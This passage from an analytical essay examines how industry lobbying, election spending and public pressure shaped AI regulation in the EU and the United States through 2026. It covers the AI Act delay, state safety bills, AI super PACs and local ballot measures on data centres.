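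The delay was not a secret either. Reuters mentioned the weakening of the Act in the headline of *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). It seems more likely that people saw reports of the delay and did not mind much. A start date is abstract, and nobody can identify a person whom a duty would have protected had it applied in 2026.

The registration clause fits the theory worst. Few voters can have heard of it, yet lawmakers rejected the Commission's cut, perhaps because Parliament's progressive groups were watching the text closely. Specialists who read every clause may substitute for public attention on small points, at least where the cost to companies is low. Machinery is harder to classify, because it dominated the negotiations and a chancellor campaigned on it, but it probably meant little to most voters. Until somebody counts the coverage of each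 clause, the omnibus offers only modest support for the attention view.

### Standards, America and a new Parliament

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up supervisory authorities. Morgan Lewis considers the late standards the main cause, alongside sustained industry pressure. The late standards convincingly explain part of the delay, because a company cannot easily prove that its software is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. Civil society groups had also asked for standards sooner.

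The late standards explain why there was a delay better than they explain its length or form. In June 2026 Morgan Lewis expected many of the standards towards the end of that year, about 12 months before the new deadline. Companies need some of that time to apply them. But lawmakers could have made the start of the duties depend on when the standards were published. They chose fixed dates instead, which will hold even if the standards arrive early. The late standards also do not explain why machinery should leave the Act's direct scope altogether.

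American pressure is another possible cause. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) argues that the Trump administration and the European far right helped technology companies weaken EU law. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports the two groups' finding that Google, Microsoft and Meta met far-right MEPs more often in the period before the proposal.

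The revision does not look as if Washington designed it, although American pressure was real. Draghi published his report before Trump won the 2024 election. The clearest exemption went to machine builders, and its best-known advocates were two European companies. The duties on the most capable models, which fall largely on American developers, stayed in place. American threats may have made the Commission more eager to appear flexible without determining which clauses it chose.

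The 2024 European election probably mattered more. It meant the centre-right could pass amendments with parties further to the right, and MEPs later demanded a wider exemption for industry than governments would accept. Dür and colleagues had treated Parliament as a frequent ally of citizen groups, but that alliance depends on which parties hold the seats.

Both sides complained about the result. The consumer organisation BEUC regretted that the Act had been weakened, while the technology association CCIA thought lawmakers should have gone further. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes similar frustration among 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies with the EU's wider effort to cut regulation. Lobbyists who say they are satisfied have less to ask for next time, so these complaints do not prove that lawmakers found a fair balance.

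### The separate proposal on data and privacy

The second proposal of November 2025 would change the EU's data protection law, and it is still going through the legislative process. Among other things, it would let developers train AI models on personal data without consent, although people could object. Data would also no longer count as personal for a company that cannot tell whom the data describe.

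Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's text with lobbying papers. By their count, seven of the eight major changes they compared across the whole package closely matched the positions of large technology companies. For example, CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE had both asked for a clearer right to train models without consent, and DIGITALEUROPE had asked for the narrower definition of personal data. This is good evidence that the companies liked the proposal but weaker evidence that they caused it, because the two NGOs chose which changes to compare and other interests had asked for some of the same things. The NGOs themselves think that insurers, not technology companies, were decisive on automated decisions.

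Governments in the Council began to reverse some of the Commission's proposals in early 2026, while Cyprus held the chair, according to *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, a LobbyControl investigation by Duffy and Bram Vranken (Duffy 2026). In March a Meta lobbyist emailed a Danish official to say he had heard about the reversals and to ask for a conversation. Ireland took over the chair in July, and in October the Council agreed on a position that restored many of the proposals and weakened some protections further.

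Duffy and Vranken attribute the change to a large lobbying campaign with support from Germany and Ireland. The timing fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, that Ireland had its own economic reasons to favour large technology companies because several have their European headquarters there. This second explanation is again closer to structural power than to lobbying.

Citizen groups opposed the package, and 127 organisations had signed an open letter against it. In its statement *KI*, noyb, an Austrian privacy group that often sues technology companies, called a leaked Irish draft a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Privacy has better-organised defenders than almost any other issue in technology policy, but they were still losing in the Council. Parliament has to agree before any of this becomes law, so the privacy groups may still win back some of what they have lost, as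 the defenders of the registration duty did.

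## The same asymmetry in the United States

American companies, like those in the EU, have far more money for lobbying than the groups that oppose them, but they have more ways to use it than companies in the EU do. They can spend unlimited sums on elections through committees called super PACs, provided the committees do not coordinate with candidates. They can also block a law more easily, because a federal bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with the support of 60 of the 100 senators, and the president can veto it. Most of the European Commission's proposals, by contrast, become law. The United States is therefore where resources should be most likely to decide who wins.

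### Money and the status quo

The best general evidence suggests that greater resources often do not bring success in lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, followed a random sample of 98 issues being lobbied on in Washington for four years each. According to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff and gathered data on 2,221 major players. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

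The study found a very strong bias towards the status quo, which helps explain the weak effect of money. But the status quo is partly the product of earlier lobbying. An industry that won a tax break 30 years ago now only has to defend it, and a study of current disputes would not count the original victory. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that money secures a place in the debate and that the problems of the poor were missing from the congressional agenda, both of which Bachrach and Baratz's theory would predict.

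Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each happened within four years. Once they accounted for the views of interest groups and of people near the top of the income scale, the average citizen's views made almost no difference. Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute. One business group had about as much influence as one mass-membership group.

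Critics have focused on the finding about the rich. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) showed that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model could not reliably separate the influence of two groups with such similar opinions. These objections weaken the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but they have little bearing on the finding about business groups.

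The status quo bias could help either side in lobbying over AI. The United States has no general federal law on AI, so a developer that wants no federal safety duties only has to stop Congress from passing them, but a developer that wants Congress to abolish a state's safety duties has to overcome the bias.

### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Congress leaves many details to federal agencies. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to more than 30 rules. Agencies tended to move the final rule in the direction business had asked for, but did not do the same for other commenters. The effect grew with the share of comments that came from business. Most of these rules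 attracted little public attention, so the result fits both Culpepper's theory of quiet politics and the view that business dominates.

One possible reason is that companies give officials information that nobody else can. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this explanation by examining what commenters on AI policy cite. They searched federal records for proposed rules and requests for information on AI, and kept the 40 to which an agency later published a response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. After removing comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from companies.

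They then used a language model to find every source that each comment cited, and checked its work against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared commenters at equal length. The last column below applies their ratios to the four citations that their model predicts for a company's comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a company | Citations in a comment of typical length |
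|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Company | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Companies cited fewer sources than every group except individuals, and most of what they cited was websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did. Civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source than companies, including laws and government documents. The differences among the top four rows could be due to chance.

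Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited about three times as many legal sources as companies did, but no more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, the figures for companies alone understate how much evidence business as a whole supplies.

Companies did not cite themselves more than other organisations did, though the researchers had also expected this, as an earlier study had found it in the food industry. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of the research companies cited from their own work, compared with 38% for universities. That comparison is based on only 117 citations by companies.

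Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They also think the result fits poorly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". But a citation is only one kind of evidence. A developer that describes what went wrong in its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still tell an agency more than a university that cites 20 articles. The researchers did not examine the purpose of each citation or the content of the websites.

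#### Why supplying evidence does not amount to influence

Evidence influences a rule only if an official reads it, believes it and changes the rule because of it. Tran and colleagues could not observe any of these steps, and many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation. Even a company cited throughout a final rule may not have changed it. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited and rejected comments from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record they can defend in court.

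Companies can also have influence without citing much evidence. A company that has already explained its position in private meetings has less reason to fill its comment with references, and an official who fears a lawsuit or a lost investment may give way without learning anything new. So companies could cite half as much as civil society groups on AI and still have the advantage that Yackee and Yackee found. The citation study does weaken one common defence of that advantage, that officials need to rely on companies because nobody else supplies evidence.

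### State safety laws

In disclosures to Congress, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. As in Brussels, these totals cover lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people lobbying on AI in Washington in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. Most worked for companies or business associations.

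Yet the main American AI safety rules have come from the states:

| Bill | Main duties on the largest developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
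| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025 |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Scott Wiener, the legislator who had introduced it, returned the next year with SB 53, which mainly required developers to disclose what they were doing. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. In New York, the legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban and a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

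Developers therefore did a good deal better than under the first drafts, but worse than if there had been no law. The AI Act had the same outcome, though California and New York imposed lighter duties. Campaigners had a powerful lawmaker on their side in each state, as Wilson's theory of policy entrepreneurs would suggest. But each state's governor could veto the bill, which gave developers a single person to persuade.

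Anthropic took a different position from its competitors. It asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators, which Anthropic denied. Sacks's accusation would fit Stigler's theory if the law hurt smaller rivals, but SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law could still favour Anthropic over a large competitor that had done less testing.

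### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and investors have asked Congress for a single national law that would replace state laws. Their argument is reasonable, since 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But a national law could also weaken or remove the duties California imposes.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors, state attorneys general, child-safety campaigners and musicians had all objected to it. Most of them wanted to keep state laws on children's chatbots, deepfakes or imitations of singers' voices and were not worried about dangerous AI models, but their opposition also protected state AI safety laws. That autumn, congressional leaders tried and failed to put a similar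 provision in a defence bill.

The status quo bias that Baumgartner and colleagues found now worked against the companies, as it had worked against those who wanted federal safety rules. But a president can act without Congress, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make state legislators hesitate to pass one. The White House also pressed a Utah lawmaker to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The lawmaker won his election in June.

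### Two networks of AI money in the 2026 elections

The dispute over state laws moved into the elections for Congress in November 2026. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 seats, by the count in White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Most of it came from two opposing networks, each with one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
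|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic, through an affiliated non-profit ($20 million in February 2026); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
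| Biggest fight | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

The figures for the first network's donors and for the Bores race come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The information about Anthropic's gift and its purpose comes from an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), a public radio station. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. However, a gift that pays for a group's other work can free money from other donors for campaigning, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds. According to White's newsletter, Citation Needed, Leading the Future also has an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

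#### The race for New York's 12th district

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in Manhattan. He lost in June, even though super PACs that favour AI safety rules outspent their opponents by about two to one. Fortune (2026) reports $19 million spent for him and $8 million against, though the totals depend on which groups are counted.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for it. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment". The race is better read as evidence that heavy spending on both sides can fail to decide the outcome, as Baumgartner and colleagues would expect.

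But Leading the Future may have cared less about one seat in Congress than about deterring other state legislators. A legislator considering a similar bill in another state could see that the original bill's sponsor had faced an $8 million campaign. If she then decided to work on housing instead, nobody would record a lobbying success. Axios doubted that the race would make future candidates back away from AI safety, and the Utah result supports that view, but some legislators may still have done so quietly.

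#### How the candidates did

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to compete, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Such records are weak evidence of influence if most of the candidates would have won without help. Leading the Future modelled itself on the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the largest network of these PACs won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 that were competitive. White thinks such groups support likely winners to gain their loyalty and to look powerful.

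AI money followed a similar pattern after the primaries. A week before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of it had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

In close races, the AI groups had poor results. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. It spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November.

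These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. The advertisements also often avoided the subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican committee that praised a Texas candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention artificial intelligence, so voters could not have learned from it what the donors wanted.

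OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. It may also have gained access that election results do not measure, since dozens of members of the new Congress won with its support and will probably take its calls. It is not yet clear whether that access will influence what Congress does.

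The split between the networks matters more for AI safety than any one result. In Brussels, safety groups have had few business allies. In the United States, Anthropic, a leading developer, has paid for a campaign on their side, and in Manhattan that side had more money than its opponents. But Anthropic could withdraw its support, as could the patrons Walker studied, and groups that depend on it may find it hard to ask for rules it dislikes.

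### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and towns such as Granville and Urbana banned all data centres. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

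Companies had a great deal to lose but did badly, partly because the harm was close to the people voting. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) explains that voters worried about electricity bills, the use of land and who controls it. They also worried about pollution. A resident can see the building site and compare this year's bill with last year's. In some places Black environmental organisers had campaigned on these problems for years, so residents did not have to start a new group.

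Olson's theory predicts this when costs are concentrated. A few thousand people near a proposed site each have a large stake and can find one another easily. The votes are therefore no evidence that the public will organise against a danger spread across the whole population.

Deciding by ballot also helped them. Voters answered one question, and no committee could rewrite their answer over the following year. Lobbyists had no rapporteur or agency official to persuade. Switzerland's vote on executive pay worked the same way. A question such as how much access an outside evaluator needs to an AI model would be much harder to put on a ballot.

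Forty losses out of 41 exaggerates national opposition, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. But opposition extended beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Candidates for higher office also took up the issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end a state data-centre tax exemption whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion.

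Companies can still build data centres elsewhere, and a neighbouring town that needs tax revenue may welcome them. A ban also wouldn't require developers to test their models. It could slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but the people who voted for it mostly wanted lower bills and a quieter town.

### What carries over to the EU

The American evidence supports the EU research finding that more money does not reliably produce victory when a dispute is open and both sides are active. It also suggests that who defends the status quo matters in both systems. American companies failed to get Congress to override state laws, just as companies in the EU have struggled to stop new laws that the Commission wanted. But no American institution can propose a law and usually see it through, as the Commission can. Supporters of AI safety rules should therefore find it easier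 to get a law passed in Brussels than in Washington, and companies with the Commission's support should also find it easier to loosen one in Brussels.

The American findings on evidence may not fully apply in Brussels. Civil society groups there can probably also supply as much published research as companies do. But an American court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important comment, so a well-documented submission has some legal force. The Commission has more freedom to ignore such a submission, and it can invite developers to private workshops regardless of how good their references are.

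Election spending is the part of the US pattern that applies least to Europe. European countries limit political donations much more strictly, and France, for instance, bans companies from giving to parties or candidates. European politicians therefore have less reason to fear that a vote on AI will bring an $8 million campaign against them. Voters also cannot decide EU law directly. The Commission must reply to a European citizens' initiative that gathers a million signatures, but it does not have to act on it. Residents who oppose a data centre in Europe can still fight it through local planning procedures, where they would have much the same advantages over the company as in the United States.

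Federalism also gave American campaigners alternatives when Congress did nothing. They could go to California and New York, and if they lost in one state, they could try the other 49. The AI Act gives companies the kind of single rulebook that Leading the Future wants, and it largely prevents national governments from adding stricter safety duties for AI models. This keeps a government that wants to attract developers from undercutting European safety rules, but it also means that if the EU weakened those rules, campaigners could not turn to member states to restore them.
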